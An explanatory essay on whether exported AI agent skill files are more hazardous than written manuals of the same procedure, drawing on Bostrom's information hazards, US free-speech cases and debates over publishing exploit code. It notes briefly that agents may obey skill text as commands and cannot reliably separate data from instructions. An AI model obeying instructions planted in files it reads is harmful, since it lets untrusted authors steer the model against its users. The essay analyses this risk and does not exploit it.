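# Are exported agent skills more than ordinary written information hazards?

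## What an exported skill is, and what the dispute is about

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. An AI agent here means a language model running inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, files and a loop in which to act. The folder must contain a file named SKILL.md and may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. By August 2026 a few dozen products could run skills, including OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, according to *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), an essay from George Washington University's open source office (GW OSPO).

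An exported skill is one that somebody has copied out of the system where its author made it. A skill is a folder of mostly plain text, so it can be copied without conversion. On the day skills launched, the programmer Simon Willison observed in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* (2025) that they can be used without Claude, because a user can ask another company's agent to read the skill file and do the task.

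Most skills concern office work and programming, and these are uncontroversial. The dispute is about whether an exported copy of a skill that contains a dangerous procedure creates a hazard that a written manual of the same procedure would not. Sceptics say it does not, because the file is an ordinary document. This position is called the document view from here on.

### How an agent loads a skill

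The format is designed so that the agent reads only as much of the folder as the task needs, a principle its designers call progressive disclosure. Agent Skills' *Specification* divides loading into three stages and sets sizes for them.

At startup, the harness gives the model the name and description of every installed skill. A skill's name can run to 64 characters and its description to 1,024, and together they take up about 100 tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, on average three-quarters of an English word.) The description has to cover both what the skill does and when to use it, because at this stage the agent has no other information about the skill.

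When a task matches a skill's description, the agent opens SKILL.md and reads all of it. The recommended maximum length is 5,000 tokens and 500 lines, though neither is a hard limit. Any further material belongs in separate files, which the agent opens only if the task requires them. The agent can also run a script without reading it, so the code takes up no space in the model's context window. As Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) points out, the amount of material in a skill is effectively unbounded because the agent doesn't have to read it all.

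Most real skills are short. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 138,133 different SKILL.md files from public sources for *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* and found a median length of 687 words, about a page and a half of print.

### A spreadsheet repair, written twice

Suppose someone deletes a column from a sales workbook and the totals turn into #REF!, the error Excel shows when a formula refers to a cell that no longer exists.

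Microsoft's *How to correct a #REF! error* is a manual page for this situation. Its example is the formula =SUM(B2,C2,D2), which breaks when the user deletes column C. The user can press Undo, or rewrite the formula with a range, =SUM(B2:D2), so that Excel adjusts it after any later deletion inside the range. The reader still has to find the page, recognise that it applies, make the change and check whether the error has gone.

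Anthropic's *XLSX* is a general spreadsheet skill, and an agent with it installed would use it for the same repair. Its description lists the file types and jobs that should trigger it, so a request to fix the totals is enough for the agent to open the instructions. The agent edits the formula with a Python library and then has to run a script from the skill's folder. The script recalculates the workbook and returns the number of errors and the locations of up to 100 faulty cells for each type of error. The agent fixes those cells and runs the script again, and it may not hand over the file while any error remains. Anthropic also included warnings about problems that a person working in Excel would never encounter. For example, opening a workbook in a certain way in Python and then saving it permanently replaces every formula with a fixed number.

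So the skill adds a trigger, a tool, a rule for when to stop and a list of mistakes that agents tend to make. It leaves out what causes a #REF! error and how to fix one. Anthropic left that to the model, which was presumably trained on many pages like Microsoft's. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Skill Transfer* that strong models carry out steps that a skill leaves unstated, while weaker models skip them.

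Academic definitions list much the same features. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable procedural artifact that covers when to act, how to carry out the task, what tends to go wrong and how to judge that the work is complete. A sceptic can fairly answer that a good manual covers all of that too. A person with Python installed could follow the XLSX skill line by line, and an agent could read Microsoft's page. The skill's script is harder for a manual to match. The survey separates skills whose supporting files are text from those whose supporting files are code, and the view that a skill is a document fits the text-based ones better.

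### Information hazards

The term information hazard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of spreading it, where the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. Many skills are wrong, and the definition excludes harm that results from their errors, such as damage to a user's workbook.

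Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the way in which the information travels, and four of the types bear on skills.

- A data hazard lies in specific detail. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. A skill with a complete dangerous procedure in it would belong here.
- An idea hazard needs no detail. The bare thought that something can work may be all the guidance a capable person requires, and the same could hold for a capable model that reads a one-line description.
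- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something potent, even when the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do harm faces a huge search among possible methods, and a pointer shortens the search.
- A template hazard comes from a pattern that others can copy. Bostrom had in mind bad role models, and mentioned business processes that a rival firm might imitate. Applying the idea to skills takes some stretching, but a skill drawn from an agent's successful attempts does pass on a way of working as well as a set of facts.

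The attention hazard rules out the version of the document view on which a skill is harmless if its contents are already on the internet. Bostrom called that inference a mistake. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress a secret can backfire by advertising its value. He declined to draw policy conclusions, because that would require weighing the harms against the many benefits of open information.

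### The document view

*Skills are docs, and docs need tech writers* (passo.uno, 2026) most plainly states the view that skills are ordinary documentation. Written by a technical writer with no interest in hazards, it criticises developers who believe they have invented something better than documentation. Skills, it argues, "literally are docs with some frontmatter sprayed on top", frontmatter being the few lines at the head of the file that hold its name and description. It adds that a language model is not a compiler, and that a skill is prose whose success depends on how well it is written. Anthropic has made similar comparisons, likening a skill to a well-organised manual and writing one to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee.

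Applied to dangerous procedures, the argument is that a skill is readable text, so anyone can open it and judge its contents, unlike a compiled program or a model's parameters. A dangerous procedure in a skill would be equally dangerous in a PDF. Authors can't recall copies of a skill that others have made, but this has been true of every manual since printing. One skill for scientific writing had more than a hundred forks (derived copies that other people keep and modify) by the time GW OSPO described it, and its author could not withdraw them. Including scripts changes little, because people have attached code to documents for decades and software has its own rules. If a model generated the skill without new information, the file may add nothing. Odell argued in *The Great Agent Skills Land Grab* that nobody needs a skill that a prompt can generate.

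This is a strong position. It explains most of what a SKILL.md file contains, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to treat the format as special.

### Four claims against it

**More uplift.** Uplift is how much better a person or model does with a given aid than with what they would otherwise have had. Those who think skills are different expect them to give more uplift than a manual, because the text suits the model that will carry it out and comes with working tools. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmark evidence that a smaller model with curated skills, meaning skills that people wrote or checked, can outperform a larger model without them. GW OSPO notes that a skill's author has the expertise and the person using it, by design, needs less. A manual for a difficult procedure still requires a reader who can perform it, and that requirement has always been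 something of a safeguard.

Skills can be produced on a larger scale than manuals, which take people time to write, because models can generate them in bulk. At least 14.4% of the files that Zhang and colleagues collected carry explicit marks of AI authorship. Community directories list about 1.9 million public skills. Nearly all of them are for harmless work, and the total doesn't tell us how many are harmful, but it does show how easily people can now produce procedures of any kind.

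Skills are easier to reuse than ordinary written information because a user can install one in a single step, without studying it first, and run it in products from competing companies. But Zhang and colleagues found at least one defect in 91.8% of the skill files they studied, often a description too vague for an agent to know when the skill applies. Many skills that are portable in principle get little use.

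A manual's reader decides what to do with its information, but an agent may treat a skill's text as orders. The software company Red Hat has pointed out that no available control reliably separates data from instructions in a model's prompt. Wix's *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*, which tested skills against the company's own documentation, found that agents with a skill followed it closely and searched less for simpler routes. If a skill can also make a model more willing to carry out a harmful task, then part of its danger has little to do with information. Bostrom's definition of information hazards excludes that part. In a footnote, he set aside harm that comes from an utterance's force as a command, such as a dictator's order to invade.

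The sceptic can reasonably reply to this last claim that any text in a model's prompt, including a pasted manual page, can steer the model. The same reply applies to the claim about uplift. Showing that a skill has an effect is therefore not enough, because its effect has to be compared with that of a document.

### Two quantities

Let the success rate be the share of tasks that an agent completes. Two differences then matter:

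- success with the skill minus success with nothing;
- success with the skill minus success with an ordinary document of the same content.

The first measures the combined effect of the skill's information and packaging, while the second measures the effect of the packaging alone. They differ by the gain that the document alone would have given, so the second can be large or small when the first is large. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

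| Invented case | With nothing | With the document | With the skill | Skill minus nothing | Skill minus document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 68% | 70% | 40 points | 2 points |
| B | 30% | 35% | 70% | 40 points | 35 points |

An experiment that compared only the skill with the empty condition would show the same 40-point gain in both cases. In case A, the document view is right about the format, because the agent needed the information and would have done almost as well with a plain text. In case B, the document helped the agent little, and most of the gain came from something about the skill, such as its order, script or checks.

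Published measurements mostly give the first quantity. In *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) noted that earlier studies had compared skills with no skill, and that none had used the raw document as the baseline on a standard test of long-document reading. Companies have made rougher comparisons between skills and documentation. On tasks that involved calling its programming interfaces, Wix found 80% completion both with skills and with documentation that its writers had improved for agents. On tasks of building app extensions, the documentation scored 85% and the skills 78%, partly because small mistakes in the skills led agents to take the wrong approach. In Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, agents passed every test when a compressed index of the documentation was always in their context, and at most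 79% with skills. Neither company gave its agents the same text both as a skill and as documentation, so these results only approximate the second quantity, but they do show that it can be zero or negative in ordinary programming work.

Which of the two quantities matters more when deciding whether to release a dangerous skill depends on what is already available. If a clear manual for the procedure is easy to find, the second quantity is close to the real uplift, and a small value is reassuring. If the skill is the first written account of the procedure, the first quantity matters more, however ordinary the format. Neither quantity measures scale or ease of reuse, which depend on how many people obtain the file and how much effort it takes to use. A modest gain for a very large number of users could matter more than a big gain for a few.

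Calling a skill "only a document" can support opposite conclusions. One is that skills need no new rule, because society already lives with manuals. The other is that whatever caution people apply to dangerous documents should already apply to skills, even without proof that the format is special. Bostrom's example of a data hazard, a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, is also a document.

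## Manuals and runnable files in court

In 1979 the US government sued to stop a political magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, a document very close to Bostrom's example. Sceptics about skills say that the law already governs dangerous documents. This case is a good place to start testing that claim, because a reader of the article would still have had to supply nearly everything needed to build the weapon. Later cases involved material that left less for the user to supply, including a manual for hired killers, which needed a reader willing to follow it, and files for 3D printing, which need little more than a printer and some plastic.

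Each dispute involved the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and none involved an AI agent.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, who wrote the article, and the magazine's editors argued that it contained only what a diligent person could find in public sources. The government replied that much of the material wasn't public, and that even public facts can become dangerous when somebody combines them. It relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids people to disclose data on the design of atomic weapons if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

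American judges almost never grant a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren granted one against an article about the hydrogen bomb, noting that it seemed to be the first of its kind in the country's history. Warren conceded that the article probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of resourceful scientists. But he thought it might let a medium-sized country move faster by helping it avoid approaches that don't work. As an example, he cited a team of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their equations for a nuclear chain reaction, a mistake that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

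This is an argument about uplift, measured in time saved. Warren also gave weight to the expertise behind the article. Morland had needed to pick out the relevant facts and ask the right questions, so his success did not mean that anyone could piece the account together. Warren ultimately relied on what he called a disparity of risk, because a later court could correct a wrongful order against a magazine, while a nuclear war would be irreversible.

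In June the magazine returned to court with evidence that the secret was already public. Officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports, which had been on the open shelves of a library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for several years. Newspapers and magazines had since printed fragments of the design. Warren (1979), again in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, refused to lift the injunction. The judge could not tell whether any foreign government had found the reports, and held that an official mistake did not put them in the public domain. The press articles were speculative, and none covered all three concepts that the government regarded as the secret. Warren saw a marked difference between setting out those three concepts precisely and mentioning many ideas that might or might not matter.

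The government abandoned the case after other newspapers published the information, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. No higher court decided whether Warren was right, so his ruling is weak precedent.

Warren's ruling is still useful for showing how one judge thought about prior publication. He treated a complete and accurate account as different from scattered hints, so a sceptic who says that a skill adds nothing because its contents are already online would have lost this argument. The way the case ended supports the sceptic more, because an order against one publisher achieves little once others can print the same material. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, had urged the two sides to settle out of court. It also warned that other technologies,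 such as recombinant DNA, could produce the same conflict.

### The murder manual

A reader could follow the instructions in *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* without an industrial base. Paladin Enterprises published the book in 1983 and sold about 13,000 copies, according to the trial court's opinion in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (vLex). Ten years later, James Perry used it to prepare for three murders. Lawrence Horn had hired Perry to kill Horn's ex-wife and their disabled eight-year-old son to get the $2 million the boy had received in an injury settlement. Relatives of the victims sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

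Before any trial, Paladin stipulated that the book was a training manual for professional killers, meaning that it agreed to have the court treat this as fact. Gillman, Graber and Whittington call this concession surprising in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*. In the wording reproduced in Voice Media Group's *If Books Could Kill*, Paladin also accepted that it had intended and known that criminals would use its books to plan and carry out murders for hire.

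Paladin's concession applied only to its request to have the case thrown out. The company presumably wanted a ruling that the First Amendment protects a publisher however bad its intentions, and at first it got one. The trial judge found the book reprehensible but could not fit it into any recognised exception to freedom of speech.

The appeals court disagreed, holding in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (4th Cir. 1997) that the First Amendment did not prevent the families from suing a publisher that had meant to help murderers and had given them detailed instructions. The detail mattered because American law strongly protects people who merely advocate crime in general terms. But the ruling depended mostly on the publisher's stipulated intent, which is why lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends.

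The judges said that even without Paladin's stipulation about its intent, a jury could reasonably have inferred that intent from the company's catalogue description and from the book itself, which was "so narrowly focused" that it was in effect aimed only at criminals. Frissell (1997), in *RICE v PALADIN ENTERPRISES*, posted this passage to a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts within weeks of the decision. No jury ever decided what Paladin intended or how much the manual had contributed to the murders. The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, and the publisher's insurer then decided that a trial was too risky, as IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case* reports. Paladin withdrew the book.

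### The statute on teaching bomb-making

Congress put a similar requirement into a criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which it passed in 1999. The law covers anyone who teaches or demonstrates how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, or who distributes information on the subject. As the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains, a person commits the crime in one of two ways:

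- by intending that somebody use the information to commit a federal crime of violence;
- by giving the information to a particular person while knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

A chemistry teacher who explains how explosives work therefore commits a crime only if the teacher hopes the lesson will lead to a bombing or knows that a student is planning one.

The bill took three Congresses to pass, partly because of First Amendment concerns. A U.S. Department of Justice report, ordered by Congress, helped its supporters. It examined how easily the public could obtain such material, whether terrorists had used it and whether the country needed new laws. The department found that bomb-making "cookbooks" were readily available, including on the internet. Congress passed the bill anyway, so it is no defence under this statute that instructions are already public.

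The law applies to information in any format, so it would cover a skill for making a biological weapon as easily as a pamphlet. But someone might post that skill on a public site out of carelessness, curiosity or a belief that all knowledge should be free. Neither part of the statute seems to cover this person, who doesn't want anyone to commit a violent crime and doesn't know who will download the file. This is a large gap for anyone worried about information hazards, which by Bostrom's definition require no ill will.

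### Source code as speech

A printed manual has no effect until a person acts on it. In the late 1990s, American courts first struggled with text that a machine can run, when federal export rules required a licence to publish strong encryption software.

The rulings depend on the distinction between source code and object code. Programmers write source code in a language that trained people can read. Other software has to translate it into object code, which is meant for machines, before a computer can run it. Judge Krause (2026) reviewed the three leading cases when deciding *Defense Distributed; Second Amendment Foundation, Inc. v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, and found them less favourable to programmers than the slogan "code is speech" suggests.

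*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) concerned a professor who wanted to publish the code for an encryption algorithm without asking for a licence. Two of the three appeals judges sided with him, reasoning that source code in cryptography counts as expression because cryptographers use it to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work. They took no position on object code. The dissenting judge regarded encryption code as a building tool whose ultimate purpose is to encrypt messages, even if academics learn from reading it. The opinion remains influential, but it is not binding precedent because the court withdrew it for a rehearing, which never took place because the case had become moot.

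In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another professor challenged the same rules so he could post encryption code on a website and show students how computers work. The Sixth Circuit went further than the *Bernstein* majority and held that the First Amendment protects all source code, because programmers can use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Under this approach, a program's function matters only when a court asks whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate it. The court chose intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to serve an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

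The defendant in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) had posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. A federal copyright law bans trafficking in such tools. The Second Circuit reasoned that whether code is protected speech depends on whom the programmer is communicating with. Commands to a computer are never protected. What a program communicates to its user is sometimes protected, depending on whether it engages the user's mind or will. Code that one programmer shows to another is presumably protected, and the court applied this to both source code and object code.

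Corley still lost. The judges upheld the ban because it targeted the program's capacity to make a computer decrypt a disc, which they held is not speech. The same file can thus be both speech and a tool, and the government has more freedom to regulate its function as a tool. The court also observed that this function doesn't become speech just because a person must take some brief action to start the program.

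### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. Its first legal fight was with the federal government over export rules. The Fifth Circuit did not decide the free speech question, and the parties then settled. *Is Code Protected Speech?* describes that case and the company's next dispute, with New Jersey.

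In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop supplying the state's residents. In November the legislature made it a crime to distribute certain files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers computer-aided design files, and other code or instructions in the form of a digital model, that can be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. It applies to a file because of what the file can be used to do, and does not require the kind of criminal intent that mattered in *Rice*.

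Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026. Judge Krause, writing for a unanimous court, agreed with the earlier decisions that the First Amendment can cover code. But she wrote that anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code involves communicating ideas, and that purely functional code gets no protection.

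Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make something happen without expressing anything. Code is also not protected expression merely because other people could learn from it. Robbing a bank can teach others how to do it, but no one has a constitutional right to rob a bank. Similarly, laws against spreading computer viruses and ransomware do not automatically violate the programmer's freedom of expression.

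Courts in the Third Circuit must now consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. Defense Distributed failed because its complaint included almost none of this information. The company listed file types, from plain text to 3D models, and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but it did not explain what the files did or which of them New Jersey had banned. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add the missing facts, and it had declined.

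So the ruling doesn't settle whether a printable gun file is speech, or whether New Jersey may ban it if it is. Commentators disagree sharply about what it means. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), written by gun-control lawyers who had supported New Jersey in the case, treats the ruling as a clear victory. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that it has improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code. Everytown's title overstates the decision, because the judges never decided whether New Jersey's reasons were good enough.

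In August, the company's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Blackman and Flores, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). They argue that the Third Circuit's rule conflicts with *Junger*, and that function should matter only after a court has accepted that code is speech. They also report that a federal trial judge in Florida adopted the five-part test within two weeks of the ruling. New Jersey first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response in September, and the state filed it on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026, docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport*). As of early December, the justices had not said whether they would hear the case.

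Because of the law, Defense Distributed now screens its visitors and refuses to send files to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. But according to its lawyers, people had already downloaded the files millions of times.

### Where a skill would fit

Blackman and Flores warn that judges will encounter new computational formats that resemble neither familiar text nor conventional software. They don't mention agent skills, but a skill written in plain English for an agent to carry out is a fair example.

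The cases about intent fit a skill best, because they don't depend on format. Someone who publishes a skill to help people commit murder, and succeeds, would be in much the same position as Paladin. The format might even make intent easier to prove, because a skill description that named a crime would be the same kind of evidence as Paladin's catalogue entry. A general chemistry skill would give a jury much less evidence of intent.

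Model-written skills are a harder case because a person might generate a thousand of them and upload them all without reading any. Liability under both *Rice* and the explosives statute depends on what a person intended or knew, and this uploader could truthfully deny knowing what was in the files. None of these courts had to consider instructions that no person wrote or read before publication.

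Warren's reasoning about prior publication also applies well to skills. If an agent has tried a difficult procedure many times and somebody turns the records into a skill with a list of mistakes to avoid, the skill helps its users get around blind alleys. But Warren had a statute specifically for nuclear weapons data, and he justified the order by the prospect of mass death. Without such a statute, and with a smaller danger, a judge would have far less reason to stop publication. *The Progressive* shows that a court can regard a compilation of public facts as a new hazard, but it gives little reason to expect that a court would order anyone to take down an ordinary harmful skill.

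It is much less clear how the distinction between expression and function applies. No court has applied the Third Circuit's five considerations to a skill. The entries below apply them to a typical one, and the results differ for the two main parts of the skill folder.

| Consideration | Written instructions | Script in the same folder |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Plain English | Source code |
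| How people use it | An agent reads it and acts; a person can read it too | An agent runs it, sometimes without reading it |
| Who communicates with whom | Author to agent, and author to any human reader | Author to computer, and author to other programmers |
| What it is for | Getting a task done, and sometimes teaching | Getting one step done |
| What it communicates | A method, often with reasons | A method, to people who read code |

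A skill's script is an easier legal case than its written instructions. Under *Corley*, a legislature could regulate the script for what it makes a computer do, even though programmers can also learn from it. The argument that a skill is only a document would therefore be weak if the skill depends on its script.

To argue that a skill's instructions are unprotected, a government lawyer would probably begin with *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, a Second Circuit decision from 2000. The defendants sold software that generated signals to buy and sell futures contracts. Customers could understand the signals but were supposed to follow them mechanically. The court denied First Amendment protection to communication that works "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient", as quoted by Blackman and Flores. If words lose protection when a person is meant to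 obey them automatically, words addressed to a machine seem to have an even weaker claim to it. The lawyer could also cite Wix's tests, in which agents followed their skills closely.

Krause's comparison with navigational charts supports the same conclusion. Courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, more like a compass than a book, because pilots rely on them and don't engage with them as arguments. Krause's source for this is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a case about people who fell ill after trusting a reference book on mushrooms. The court refused to hold the publisher liable as the maker of a defective product, because the book was "pure thought and expression". A skill resembles the mushroom book in form, but an agent uses it more as a pilot uses a chart.

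The publisher's lawyer could fairly reply that a person can learn the procedure by reading the file, which is hardly true of object code. The file also does nothing without a model and a harness. Defense Distributed similarly argues that its gun files need a printer, other software and human judgement. A language model interprets what it reads and may depart from it or refuse. The judges in *Vartuli* were thinking of human recipients, so they had no reason to ask whether this counts as the intercession of a mind.

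The answer could also depend on how someone distributes the file. Because the Third Circuit looks at actual use, the same 700 words might be fully protected in a blog post for human readers but less protected in a package that people install without opening. Under *Junger*, the method of distribution would matter less at first, since a court would treat the text as speech in both places and consider its function later, when it assessed the government's reasons.

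New Jersey's gun law would not settle these questions, because it covers only digital models. Krause pointed out that it does not cover plain text files about firearms legislation. It probably would not cover a skill that explained in English how to print a gun either, unless the folder also held a printable model. To cover written instructions for agents, a legislature would need a new law, and a defendant would argue that it censors ordinary English prose.

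The document view would help that defendant, because judges let governments regulate a tool more readily than a text. If courts accepted that view, the publisher of a dangerous skill would have roughly the protection that Paladin had, and in most cases liability would depend on proof of what the publisher intended or knew.

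## Exploit code and vulnerability reports

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner has not allowed, such as reading private files or taking over a server. It is the closest existing counterpart to a dangerous skill, because people write it down and share it widely, a computer can run it, and both attackers and defenders use it. A company can check whether its own servers are vulnerable by running the same file that a criminal could run against someone else's.

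Public flaws usually have a written description too. Each one gets an entry in an international list called CVE, and the vendor typically publishes a patch to correct the code and an advisory, which is a short account of the problem and its severity. An advisory is close to a manual, since its reader still has to work out how to mount an attack, while the author of an exploit has already done that work. Security records therefore let researchers compare runnable instructions with a plain document on the same subject, which is hard to do elsewhere.

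### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was attacking Exchange, its email server software, through four previously unknown flaws. Other groups soon joined in, and attackers broke into at least 30,000 servers in the United States. The following week an independent researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted a proof of concept on GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. The code demonstrated an attack that combined two of the four flaws. GitHub took it down within hours, according to Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub*.

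GitHub acknowledged that such code has educational and research value, but said its rules did not allow a proof of concept for a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were exploiting. Jang didn't object to the removal, and said the code needed some tweaks to work and was meant to warn people to patch their servers. Three other researchers told a news site that they got it working with some adjustments.

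Many security researchers were angrier than Jang. CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argued that a public exploit can be the incentive an organisation needs to install a patch. Tavis Ormandy regretted that nobody can share tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Tenable's *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* adds that the removal kept defenders from analysing the code while attackers went on breaking into servers. Some critics also accused GitHub of a double standard, because it had hosted exploits for patched flaws in other companies' products and a patch for Exchange was available too.

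Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, disputed that last charge in Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*, saying he had seen GitHub remove code aimed at other companies' products. Malwarebytes (2021) had some sympathy for the removal because tens of thousands of servers still lacked the patch. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary thought researchers should study exploits privately and publish defensive advice based on what they learn.

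Much of this disagreement was about who would gain from the code. The groups already inside Exchange servers didn't need Jang's code, but less skilled criminals might have. The tweaks Jang mentioned were a small barrier to those criminals, and a capable AI agent could probably now remove that kind of barrier.

GitHub revised its rules that June after a month of public consultation. As GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explains, the company now explicitly permits dual-use security research and assumes that people who post it mean well. It forbids anyone to use the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or data loss. For dual-use code, GitHub reserves the right to step in only in rare cases, when three things are true:

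- the abuse of the code is very widespread;
- an unlawful attack or malware campaign is under way;
- the attackers are using GitHub itself to deliver the code.

Even then, GitHub usually just puts the file behind a login. It removes a file only as a last resort, where a login isn't possible, as with the single-file format Jang had used. It makes restrictions temporary where feasible, lets owners appeal, and does not try to purge every copy. Under this test the company would have had a weaker case against Jang, because its stated reason in March was that attackers were exploiting the flaw, not that they were fetching the code from GitHub.

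A skill for breaking into computers, posted on GitHub as research, would probably get the same presumption of good faith, but it might not if it were posted on a skill registry. GitHub's policy ends by describing npm, a registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages, as a place for installing and running code rather than for research. Skill registries are more like npm than like an archive of research code, because their users mostly install files without studying them. GitHub's distinction depends on what people do with a file, which was also the Third Circuit's concern when it asked whether code is speech.

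### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments had tried a broader restriction in 2013, when the 41 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement (42 since India joined) agreed to control exports of systems that command and deliver "intrusion software" and of technology for developing it. The arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and on technology with both civilian and military uses. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they had wanted to curb the trade in commercial surveillance systems and had not meant to restrict the exploits that researchers use.

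The control did affect at least one seller of exploits. Just Security reported that VUPEN, a French firm that supplied the US National Security Agency, had announced it would sell only to approved government agencies in approved countries.

But when the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, security companies objected that the definition was vague enough to cover much of their ordinary work. Many of them also felt that the rule would stifle international research, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015). *Cyber surveillance* (2018), by the law firm Covington, lists defensive products that companies feared the rule would cover, including penetration-testing tools and self-updating antivirus programs. Metasploit, a widely used testing tool, could have needed an export licence, according to The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest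 Wassenaar meeting* (2017).

Moussouris had a more basic objection, which applied to documents as much as programs. A researcher who finds a flaw has to explain it to the vendor, who may be in another country, and the most useful explanation often includes a way to trigger the flaw. If that explanation counts as technology for developing intrusion software, the researcher needs a licence before warning the vendor. In The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar 'cyberweapons' agreement under Trump*, Moussouris called the control's aims noble but said it would interfere with the internet's ability to defend itself.

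The Commerce Department tried to reassure its critics by answering 32 frequently asked questions, but the answers prompted more objections. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told the industry that the United States would seek to remove the control. American negotiators failed to persuade the other members that December, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, but won changes a year later. By then every other member had put the 2013 wording into its national rules, according to an opinion piece in The Hill by a member of the American negotiating group.

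The December 2017 changes exempted vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw so it can be fixed) and cyber incident response from licensing. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the change, as did the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, quoted by CyberScoop. The Commerce Department's export office, BIS, also mentions both activities in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), issued for a later American rule.

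Negotiators took four years to add an exemption for people who were warning others about flaws. Anyone drafting a rule for dangerous skills could easily make the same mistake of leaving one out, because a skill for finding holes in a network looks much the same whether its user means to fix them or exploit them. The exemption they eventually added depends on why people share the information. That works better for a researcher who writes to one vendor than for a public registry, where the person who posts a file cannot know why each visitor wants it.

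### Does publishing exploits help attackers?

Moussouris's argument for publication predicts that organisations will patch faster once an exploit is public. The most detailed evidence on this is in the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021). Kenna Security, which sells vulnerability management software, commissioned the study and supplied much of the data. The analysts examined almost 60,000 flaws added to the CVE list from 2017 to 2020 and tracked how quickly nearly 500 organisations fixed them. Security sensors, many of them made by Fortinet, provided evidence of attacks.

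Few flaws become dangerous in practice. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, 3.7% had detected attacks, and only 1.3% had both. Attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code was released before the patch than when the patch came first. An earlier volume put the difference at 47 days, and the figure grows with the length of time studied, so its exact size means little.

Defenders did not appear to gain a compensating benefit. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploits were published before a patch, against 53 days for the others. Security vendors also took longer to release detection signatures, the patterns their products use to recognise an attack. The Cyentia Institute concluded that publishing exploits before patches helps attackers more than defenders.

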